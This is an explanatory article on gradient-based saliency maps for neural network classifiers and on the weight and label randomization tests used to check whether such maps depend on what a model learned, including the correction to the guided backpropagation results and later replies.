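# Gradient saliency maps under randomization and manipulation tests

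## Gradient saliency maps and how they are computed

A gradient saliency map is an array with the same shape as a neural network's input. Each entry scores how much one output of the network responds to the input value at that position. This score is called the attribution of that feature. For a photograph, the positions are pixels, and people view the map as a heatmap beside the picture. In a photograph of a bird in a tree, the heatmap should be bright over the bird and dark over the branches. For text, the positions are tokens. Most of these maps take little computation because the scores come from derivatives, which any software for training neural networks already computes.

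Researchers proposed the best-known saliency maps between 2009 and 2017, mostly to find out why a classifier assigned one label rather than another. Researchers disagree about whether the maps are suitable for this purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of several image classifiers with random numbers and found that some popular maps, including those produced by guided backpropagation, hardly changed.

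### From pixels to a logit and back

An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Layers of units compute the logits from the pixels. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. In nearly all the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU, max(t, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A convolutional network applies the same small filter of weights at every position in the image, and each filter's outputs, arranged by position, form a feature map.

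Backpropagation runs through the layers from output to input. For a saliency map, it starts at one logit with the value 1 and applies the chain rule layer by layer. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the signal by the weight on each input. At a ReLU, it passes the signal unchanged if the unit was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. The signal that reaches each pixel is the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel's value. Training uses the same procedure but starts from a measure of error and uses the result to change the weights, which stay fixed when computing a saliency map.

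The case for reading that derivative as importance starts from a linear model. If the logit is S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, then its derivative with respect to xᵢ is just the weight wᵢ, and a feature with a large weight moves the score a lot. A deep network is far from linear. Near one particular image x₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at x₀. This is the argument that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave at Oxford for the plain gradient:

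attribution of xᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, taken at x = x₀

They also interpreted the size of the derivative as showing which pixels need to change least to move the score most. For their published maps, they took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, discarding the sign, and kept the largest value across the three colour channels. They used logits rather than probabilities. In a companion technique, which synthesises an image typical of a class, they had noticed that lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

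Explaining classifications by gradients is older than deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues explained single decisions by the gradient of the predicted class probability. One of their models predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and its gradients agreed with what chemists knew about toxic groups of atoms, including that steroids are immune to some of them. They also noted that the gradient is zero where the predicted probability peaks, even for a feature that decides the class, a weakness the method still has. For models distorted by outliers, they suggested averaging the gradients in a small box around the input, eight years before SmoothGrad introduced a similar average.

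### Changing the rule at the ReLU

Maps of the plain gradient look noisy. Two methods gave cleaner pictures by altering what happens at each ReLU on the way down.

The deconvolutional network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) was originally meant to show which pattern in an image had activated a given unit in the network. It keeps that unit's activation, sets the others in the layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by repeating three steps. It undoes the pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood) using a record of where those values were, applies a ReLU to the signal, and runs the filters in reverse. Simonyan and his co-authors showed that all but the ReLU step match ordinary backpropagation.

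In Freiburg, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without any pooling, which left the deconvolutional method with no record of positions to work from, and for the higher layers it failed to give sharp pictures. So they combined its rule with that of the plain gradient and called the result guided backpropagation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the three rules into one notation. Let y be the value that entered the ReLU on the way up, and R the signal that arrives from above on the way down. The signal that goes on to the layer below is then:

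| Method | Signal passed down |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

The plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the same result in a network without ReLUs. With ReLUs, only the plain gradient is a derivative of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues noted in a figure caption. They made guided backpropagation discard negative signals because these belong to units that lower the output being visualised, so the method deliberately leaves out evidence against a class.

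### Multiplying, averaging and coarsening

Other methods keep the true derivative and do something with it afterwards. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the product of gradient and input is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that the feature adds to the score, which is arguably a better measure of "importance" than the weight alone. But a pixel with the value zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the network does with it. If black is coded as zero, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and also warns that an edge in the photograph can show up in the product when the gradient has none.

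Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, is a reply to the zero-gradient problem. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Integrated gradients can still give a score to a feature whose influence has levelled off at the input x, because it also counts gradients from earlier on the line between the baseline and x, where the output was rising. The method was derived from a set of axioms, including completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output at x minus the output at the baseline.

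SmoothGrad averages too, but over noisy copies of the input, and one can lay it over any other map M:

smoothed map at x = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with n fresh draws of Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivative for one pixel in a ReLU network along a short path between two images that looked identical, and found that it changed considerably. They conjectured that such small-scale fluctuations are meaningless, so a local average of the derivative should be a better guide than its value at one point. To compute the average, they added random noise to copies of the image. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well and that the maps stopped improving after about 50 copies.

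Grad-CAM gives up fine detail. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, started from the observation that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog" when an image contains both animals. Their method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to parts of objects and still have a place in the image. Call the feature maps there A¹, A², and so on, each with Z positions. The method averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, then adds the maps up with those weights and keeps the positive part:

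αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. To get a sharper picture, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the grid to the size of the image and multiplied it pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM. Its fine detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation.

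### One small network, worked through

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output S = h₂ − 2h₁. At the input (2, 1), h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, so S = 1.

Both units are active. In the backward pass, h₂ receives the signal 1 and h₁ receives −2. The plain gradient uses both signals. For x₁ it is 1 + (−2) = −1, and for x₂, which enters h₁ with a minus sign, it is 1 + 2 = 3. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers S from 1 to 0.9, which matches the gradient of −1. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal at h₁ to zero, so only the path through h₂ remains and each input gets 1.

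| Method, at the input (2, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad on the plain gradient, σ = 0.5 | about −0.84 | about 2.84 |
| Deconvolutional rule | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in S when the input is set to zero | 0 | 3 |

Guided backpropagation therefore flips the sign of x₁. Under the derivative, increasing x₁ lowers the score, but under guided backpropagation it raises the score as much as increasing x₂ does. Taking absolute values would hide the sign change, but the two inputs would still have equal values instead of the derivative's three-to-one ratio in favor of x₂. The pair (1, 1) is the gradient of h₂ alone, which is the network without its inhibiting half.

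Integrated gradients agrees with gradient times input because both units stay active all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the gradient is the same along the whole path. With σ = 0.5, about 8% of SmoothGrad's noisy copies land where x₂ exceeds x₁ and h₁ is inactive. The gradient there is (1, 1), which moves the average slightly toward (1, 1). The deconvolutional rule gives the same result as guided backpropagation here, and would differ only if a positive signal reached an inactive unit.

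The last row shows that setting x₁ to zero leaves S unchanged, because the decrease through h₂ and the increase through h₁ cancel. Yet a small increase in x₁ lowers S, and its share in the sum is −2. All three results are correct, so whether x₁ counts as important depends on which one is used, even though every weight in the function is known.

### How people judged the maps

For a real classifier, there is no known correct map to compare a saliency map against. In their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that infinitely many maps fit because there is only one prediction to explain but as many unknown scores as features. Axioms such as completeness narrow the choice, but in their view even a map that satisfies these axioms may explain nothing useful.

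Ideally, a saliency map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model's output depends on rather than what looks plausible to a viewer. Selvaraju and colleagues drew this distinction early and expected faithfulness and plausibility to diverge, since a perfectly faithful account of a deep network would be the whole network, which nobody can read. To measure faithfulness, they compared maps against occlusion, a method Zeiler and Fergus had introduced along with their deconvolutional network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image after another and records how far the class score falls. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with these occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their maps were more faithful than all existing ones. The ranking may be right, but a correlation of 0.26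 is low, and occlusion is a flawed reference because, as Wang and colleagues point out, covering part of an image also damages it, and the damage itself can lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object and used them to build an object finder. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, it had an error of 46.4 per cent without any training on object positions, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is fair evidence that the derivatives tend to be large on objects, but it doesn't show what the classifier relies on. Zeiler and Fergus had a photograph of a car in which the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer did not respond to the part that mattered most to the classification. The feature responded to lettering, while covering the wheel did the most harm to the classification. Most of the early papers offered less measurement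 than Simonyan and colleagues did. Springenberg and colleagues, for example, argued for guided backpropagation on the grounds that its pictures are sharper and cleaner.

Studies with human viewers have the same gap. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps made from images with two kinds of object, and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, but only 44 per cent with guided backpropagation, which is worse than guessing. This result is some evidence of whether a map is specific to a class. In their other study, 54 workers compared maps from two classifiers that had made the same correct prediction, and rated the more accurate classifier as more reliable. Guided backpropagation also produced this effect, though more weakly. A viewer can thus come to trust the right network through a map that leaves out half of what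 the network computed.

Smilkov and colleagues wrote in *SmoothGrad* that they had no ground truth for judging saliency maps, so they would follow earlier work and judge by eye. Their first criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not the background. They looked through 200 images and found their own method more coherent than integrated gradients or the plain gradient. But if a classifier recognises gazelles partly by the grass, its map should highlight grass, and this criterion would mark that map down. They also conceded that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might really be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing them away makes the map look better but less accurate.

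The impression a map makes also depends on whether it shows signed or absolute values and on how it handles extreme scores. Without a cap at about the 99th percentile, a map can come out almost entirely black.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of a classifier trained on ImageNet with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, so a viewer who judged by appearance could have accepted that output as an explanation of the classifier.

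## The weight and label randomization tests

An edge detector's output can pass for an explanation because viewers can't tell from a single picture whether a network helped produce it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared maps in pairs, which doesn't require knowing what a correct map looks like. They computed a map for a trained network, destroyed something the network had learned, computed the map again for the same image, and measured how much the two maps differed. They took the idea from randomization tests in statistics, where an analyst compares a real experiment with a deliberately shuffled copy.

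### What an invariance rules out

Every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its maps. Some are harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the plain gradient, and it shouldn't, because the softmax probabilities stay the same too. An invariance is a problem only when someone uses the maps for a task that requires them to reflect the change. A map that looks the same after random numbers replace the network's weights can't help a developer find out whether something is wrong with those weights. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example of invariance to the training labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network learns from randomly assigned diagnoses, the map never explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

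Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map which depends only on the architecture could still be useful for a task where the architecture is enough. The architecture contributes a good deal. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the workshop paper from which the tests grew, cites an experiment in which a convolutional network with random weights turned pictures of handwritten digits into features good enough for a test error of 2 per cent. A map computed from a network with random weights can therefore still show something of the picture.

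Failing a test rules a method out for a task, but passing doesn't show that the method is good. For example, noise from a random number generator seeded with the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed. One of the three reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, made much the same point, that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

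### Randomizing from the output down

The weight randomization test has a cascading form and an independent form. In cascading randomization, the experimenter replaces the weights of the layer that computes the logits with random numbers and computes the map. The experimenter then repeats this for each layer below in turn, keeping the layers above random, until no learned weights remain. In independent randomization, the experimenter randomizes only one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer.

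The cascade starts at the last layer, so even its first step is informative. That layer determines which combinations of features count as a bird or a dog. Randomizing its weights makes the predictions worthless but leaves every earlier filter intact. A map that explains the prediction should therefore change at this first step.

Take again the small network with two inputs, in which h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and S = h₂ − 2h₁. Suppose the random draw for the output layer gives S = 0.5h₂ − 0.2h₁. The next draw changes the hidden units as well, to h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ − 0.1x₂). At the input (2, 1), the scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

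| Method | Learned weights | Output layer random | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, 3) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.11, −0.13) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.15, −0.05) |

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map before comparing it, which makes (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) identical. Randomizing the output layer therefore leaves the guided backpropagation map unchanged, but it flips the plain gradient for x₁ from negative to positive. Once the hidden units have random weights too, both maps differ from the originals. If the random output weights had had other signs, guided backpropagation would also have changed at the first step, so in a network this small the outcome is partly luck.

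The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The copy that Adebayo and colleagues used ranked the correct class in its top five for 93.9 per cent of the test images. They randomized it block by block in 17 steps, each time replacing the filter weights, the added constants and the variables of batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (items of clothing in the same small grey format). On the digits, their test accuracies were 99.2 and 98.7 per cent respectively.

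A NeurIPS reviewer asked how much the results depended on how the weights were re-initialised. Adebayo and colleagues had drawn the new weights from a truncated normal distribution. They repeated the tests with a uniform distribution and got the same results.

### Four scores for the likeness of two maps

Two of the four scores are versions of the Spearman correlation, which replaces the values in each map by their ranks and correlates the ranks. One version keeps the signs, while the other takes absolute values first, so that a pixel that strongly lowers the class score ranks close to one that strongly raises it. The third score is SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, here five pixels wide. Adebayo and colleagues computed the fourth score by dividing each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, tallying the directions of the edges in each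 cell, and correlating the tallies of the two maps. They used SSIM and the edge tallies only for ImageNet, since both suit natural images better than digits on a black background.

They also checked that none of the scores is high for unrelated maps. Using 50 ImageNet photographs, they compared real maps with random noise and pairs of noise maps with each other. Nearly all the averages were within 0.005 of zero, and the highest was 0.078, for the edge tallies of two noise maps. This check gives a baseline for maps that contain no trace of the photograph. It doesn't measure how high the scores would be for two maps that share only the photograph, which turned out to be the relevant comparison for several methods.

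### Maps that changed

The plain gradient changed when the top layers lost their learned weights. So did Grad-CAM, and Adebayo and colleagues list these two as passing.

Grad-CAM's result is less clear-cut than the plain gradient's. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's coarse maps are nearly flat within a window of five pixels, and two nearly flat windows get a high SSIM score whatever the maps show. Still, Grad-CAM's pass rests on the maps' appearance and rank correlation, and it would have failed on SSIM alone.

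A map that reacts to damaged weights could warn a user that the weights are damaged. The NeurIPS reviewer who had pointed out that the tests find only bad explanations also wondered whether they favour methods that people can use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied this by asking 54 people to act as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. They firmly rejected a classifier whose top layer had been re-initialised, because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps. The researchers caution that this may be peculiar to dog breeds, since people who know nothing about a subject cannot check the labels. The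 study still gives no evidence that a method's sensitivity to the weights helped anyone notice the damage.

### Guided backpropagation and the correction

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at all in any network or data set, however many layers they randomized. Randomizing single layers also left the maps almost unchanged. They concluded that some widely used methods are independent of both the model's weights and its training data, but this was too strong a conclusion for guided backpropagation.

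Before the paper by Adebayo and colleagues was published, a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether its implementation of guided backpropagation was correct. The submission seemed to say that the method sets activations to zero, when it actually sets gradients to zero. The reviewer also found that the Guided Grad-CAM maps were identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. That should be impossible, because Guided Grad-CAM has to be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, yet one Guided Grad-CAM map was nonzero in the top left corner, where Grad-CAM was zero. The reviewer did not think that any of the paper's weaknesses invalidated its main result, and gave it a score of 7.

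In November 2020, almost two years after the conference, Adebayo and colleagues posted a revised version of the paper, having rerun the guided backpropagation experiments because of a bug. The reviewer's question was also about guided backpropagation, but it may not have been about the bug. They also put an erratum in their code repository, correcting an earlier version's claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to randomizing the weights. Its maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts the maps.

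The paper's wording still does not fully match its erratum. The revised text describes guided backpropagation as showing no change "regardless of model degradation". An appendix also includes a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and the caption still calls its guided backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. The copy's lower layers are also random, so the caption is hard to reconcile with the erratum.

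Later accounts have repeated the uncorrected claim. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that guided backpropagation gives a similar map "all the way, even after a global change of the model", and in 2024 Wang and colleagues still described guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as independent of the model's parameters.

The corrected finding is narrower but still damaging, and it does not depend on the code that had the bug. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used different software and found that guided backpropagation maps of VGG-16 stayed identical when the last layer was given random weights. Six other methods that alter the rules of backpropagation, including the deconvolutional network, also gave maps that did not depend on the later layers. Of the eight methods they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. It propagates differences from a reference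 input back through the network instead of derivatives. In *Debugging Tests*, Adebayo and colleagues also ran the cascade on VGG-16 and limited their claim to the higher layers.

A guided backpropagation map carries information about a network, mainly about its early filters, and two networks with different early filters will get different maps. The randomization test therefore gives no reason to abandon the method if the goal is to see which fine patterns those filters respond to. But the weights of the last layer turn features into a class. If randomizing those weights doesn't change the map, then the map doesn't explain why the network chose that class, which is mostly what people wanted it to explain.

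### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test changes the training data but not the training procedure. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled three, and trained the small networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. Deep networks can do this, but they have to memorise the labels one image at a time because the labels no longer have anything to do with the pictures. On new images, they do no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with a network trained this way and with one of the same design trained on the true labels.

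The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation maps also changed in this test, but a viewer could easily miss the difference. For a handwritten zero, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores over most of the digit. It looks like a reasonable explanation of why the network recognised a zero, even though this network could not recognise one.

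However, a map may stay similar even if the method is sound. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that a network could use the same features to classify an image as to memorise it. This is quite plausible on MNIST. A network that has to memorise that a particular seven is labelled a three can only use the strokes, because the rest of the image is black. A faithful map would then highlight the strokes both for this network and for one trained on the true labels. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see a difference, and raised the paper's rating to 8 after reading the reply from Adebayo and colleagues, but still thought the paper lacked a thorough discussion of this test.

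A large change in the map after label randomization is also hard to interpret, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starting weights would also give somewhat different maps. The weight test gives stronger evidence. When only the last layer is randomized, the experimenter knows exactly what has changed and that it matters for the prediction.

In practice, a more common problem is that a few labels are wrong and someone wants to find them. For *Debugging Tests*, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs. They compared each mislabelled training image's map with the map of the same image from a network trained with its correct label. For every method they tried, including the plain gradient, the SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99. They concluded that the maps might be ineffective for finding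 mislabelled examples. So although the plain gradient responds when all the labels are shuffled, it reveals little about whether a single image is mislabelled. This finding rests on SSIM alone, which had also favoured Grad-CAM.

### Maps that kept their look and lost their signs

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In the main ImageNet example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The Spearman correlation of the absolute values, SSIM and the score for edge directions all stayed high. When the signs were kept, the Spearman correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the maps no longer reliably showed whether a given pixel counted for or against the class. Maps from networks trained on shuffled labels also still showed the digit clearly,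 but with altered signs. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

The outline comes from multiplying by the input. In a linear model with random weights, the plain gradient is white noise, while integrated gradients produces the input image with noise on it. To isolate the effect, Adebayo and colleagues removed the network, multiplied an input by two different sets of random numbers, and compared the products. They found that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially when the input is mostly zeros.

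A short calculation reproduces both experimental results without a network. Suppose that 80 per cent of an image's pixels are zero, as in a digit drawn on black, and that two gradients for it consist of unrelated random numbers, positive and negative equally often. Multiplying each gradient by the image gives two maps that are zero at the same 80 per cent of positions. The maps' Spearman correlation is at least 0.98 when pixels are ranked by absolute value, with tied pixels sharing a rank, and about zero when they are ranked by signed value.

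The reviewer who doubted the label test thought the special role of zero was the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input, and that the surviving outline was a side effect of it. These methods give no importance to a pixel whose value is zero. That makes some sense on MNIST, where zero means there is no stroke, but in a photograph there is no reason black should count for less than grey or white. Adebayo and colleagues had shown the effect mainly on MNIST in the version under review, and they added ImageNet results after the reviews. The outline persists there too, though a photograph has far fewer zeros to preserve it.

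The verdict depends on whether one trusts a score that emphasizes the surviving outline or one that emphasizes the scrambled signs, and the same research group's verdicts shifted within 2018. In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation of the plain gradient and of integrated gradients fell at first and then held up well as more of Inception v3 was randomized, while gradient times input changed the most of all the methods. They concluded that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those from networks with learned weights. They revised the analysis after a reply from Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the correlation both with and without signs, and in that paper the plain gradient passes.

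## How the choice of similarity score and task changes the verdict

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, defending only integrated gradients, and only on MNIST. They argued that the paper's method of measuring similarity would have produced a high score for any two networks. They did not claim that integrated gradients produces trustworthy maps.

### Zeros that both maps share

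With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network's weights are, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. Taking absolute values makes zero the lowest possible score, so these pixels tie for the lowest rank in the maps from both the trained and the randomized network. The rank correlation between the two maps then mostly reflects that they come from the same image.

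Ten pixels are enough to see the effect. Eight are black and score zero in both maps, while the other two swap places:

| | Pixels 1 to 8 | Pixel 9 | Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score in map A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute score in map B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank in map A | 4.5 each | 9 | 10 |
| Rank in map B | 4.5 each | 10 | 9 |

The eight black pixels are tied, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 8, which is 4.5. The mean rank over all ten pixels is 5.5, so each black pixel deviates from it by −1 and the other two by 3.5 and 4.5. The products of the deviations add up to 8 + 2 · (3.5 · 4.5) = 39.5, and the squared deviations in each map add up to 8 + 3.5² + 4.5² = 40.5. The Spearman correlation is therefore 39.5/40.5, or 0.975, even though it is −1 over the two pixels that a network could influence.

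For a large image in which a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the same arithmetic gives:

expected Spearman correlation = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

The rank correlation is already 0.86 when only half the pixels are zero. Sundararajan and Taly simulated the effect with random positive vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and got a correlation above 0.8 with half the entries set to zero.

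They then recomputed the correlation for 50 images without the black pixels. It dropped sharply as soon as the output layer had random weights, and levelled off at about 0.4, which is roughly the score of two maps that share nothing except the picture. When they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated random vectors, the correlation of the absolute values averaged 0.424, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. This is because a bright pixel in the middle of a stroke tends to get a large product both times, and a grey pixel at the edge a small one. The original noise checks lacked this reference value. With the signs kept, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

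Sundararajan and Taly also argued that the digit stayed visible in the maps because they showed absolute values. When they drew positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as they randomized more layers, and whole strokes broke into disjointed pieces. Even these pictures hide changes in the attributions' overall size, because each map is scaled to the full range of brightness. By completeness, the attributions sum to the gap between the logit for the digit and the logit for a black image, and that gap shrank towards zero as the weights became random.

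The reply refutes the numerical case against integrated gradients on MNIST but is weaker against the visual case. Sundararajan and Taly wrote that people look at the pictures and not at the correlations, and they left open how viewers would interpret the difference between signed maps. Someone who displays absolute values will still see a map that appears to explain the digit, even though the network has learned nothing.

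### Taking out the input multiplier

Few pixels in photographs are exactly black, so shared zeros cannot account for the outline that survives there. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), at Facebook AI, tested the role of the multiplier (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in integrated gradients. They randomized an Inception network from the top down and computed integrated gradients both with the multiplier and without it, which leaves only the average gradient.

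The maps looked random from about the third step of the cascade without the multiplier, but still showed the photograph with it. The SSIM between original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without. But the Spearman correlation fell close to zero at the first step for both versions and stayed there. The same integrated gradients maps would therefore fail the test under SSIM and pass it under Spearman correlation.

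Numerical error may also account for part of the change in the maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the change in output when the input is perturbed. Averaged over ten images, it was 2.8 for the trained network and more than 1,200 after they randomized the classifier and the block below it. They suspect that random weights make the network's function less smooth, so a sum over a limited number of points no longer approximates the integral well. Infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, which makes the jump hard to interpret. Still, if the approximation is poor, using more points on the path would remove some of the difference between the two maps.

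The same method behaved differently on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token as a long vector of numbers, so they summed each vector's attributions to get one score per token. Randomizing just the top layer changed the maps, with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity was near zero. A token's vector has no outline for the multiplier to carry over, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel in the sum.

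Put together, these experiments give integrated gradients a different verdict depending on the data and the score:

| Data | Similarity score | Value after randomization | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Spearman, absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 | fail |
| MNIST | Spearman, absolute values, non-black pixels | about 0.4, as for random vectors | pass |
| MNIST | Spearman, signed values, all pixels | 0 | pass |
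| Photographs | SSIM | about double the value without the multiplier | fail |
| Photographs | Spearman | near 0 | pass |
| Film reviews | Cosine similarity | near 0 | pass |

Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a small sample of images, but the advice they draw from it is easy to follow. They suggest computing the map with and without the multiplier to see how much of the structure disappears. The drawback of dropping the multiplier permanently is that the attributions no longer add up to the difference in output.

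### The task as a confounder

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its poor results need another explanation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined whether the images could provide one. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar objection to the label randomization test, arguing that an MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a sound method may highlight the digit for a random network as well as for a trained one. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem because most of its photographs show one centred object that matches the label.

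Yona and Greenfeld expressed this as a causal graph. The task determines which weights a network learns, and it also determines which images the experimenter uses for the maps. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two things whose effects the experimenter wants to separate. The standard remedy is to compare within each task and average over tasks:

effect of training on the map of x = Σₜ Pr(task t given x) · [map(x, network trained on t) − map(x, random network)]

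The original test is the special case in which the sum contains only the natural task. To add others, they built tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For a whole digit, the guided backpropagation map of this network clearly differed from that of a random one.
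- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached an accuracy of 0.99. The maps highlighted the object that mattered for each network's task.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The label was always the class from the espresso group. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.77, and its maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. The maps of a random network, and of ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, covered both.

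Plain and guided backpropagation did equally well throughout. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. They show example maps rather than similarity scores over many images, so the comparison relies on visual inspection, which the randomization tests were meant to replace. More importantly, most of the comparisons were with a network that was random in every layer, including the early filters, and nobody now disputes that guided backpropagation reflects those filters. The result that counts against guided backpropagation concerns the last layer alone. The espresso task comes closer to testing this, since the network without fine-tuning already had learned filters. But a network can learn to ignore baboons by deactivating the units that respond to them, and guided backpropagation passes nothing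 through an inactive unit. This probably explains how the method could give the right answer on that task without using the last layer's weights in any detail.

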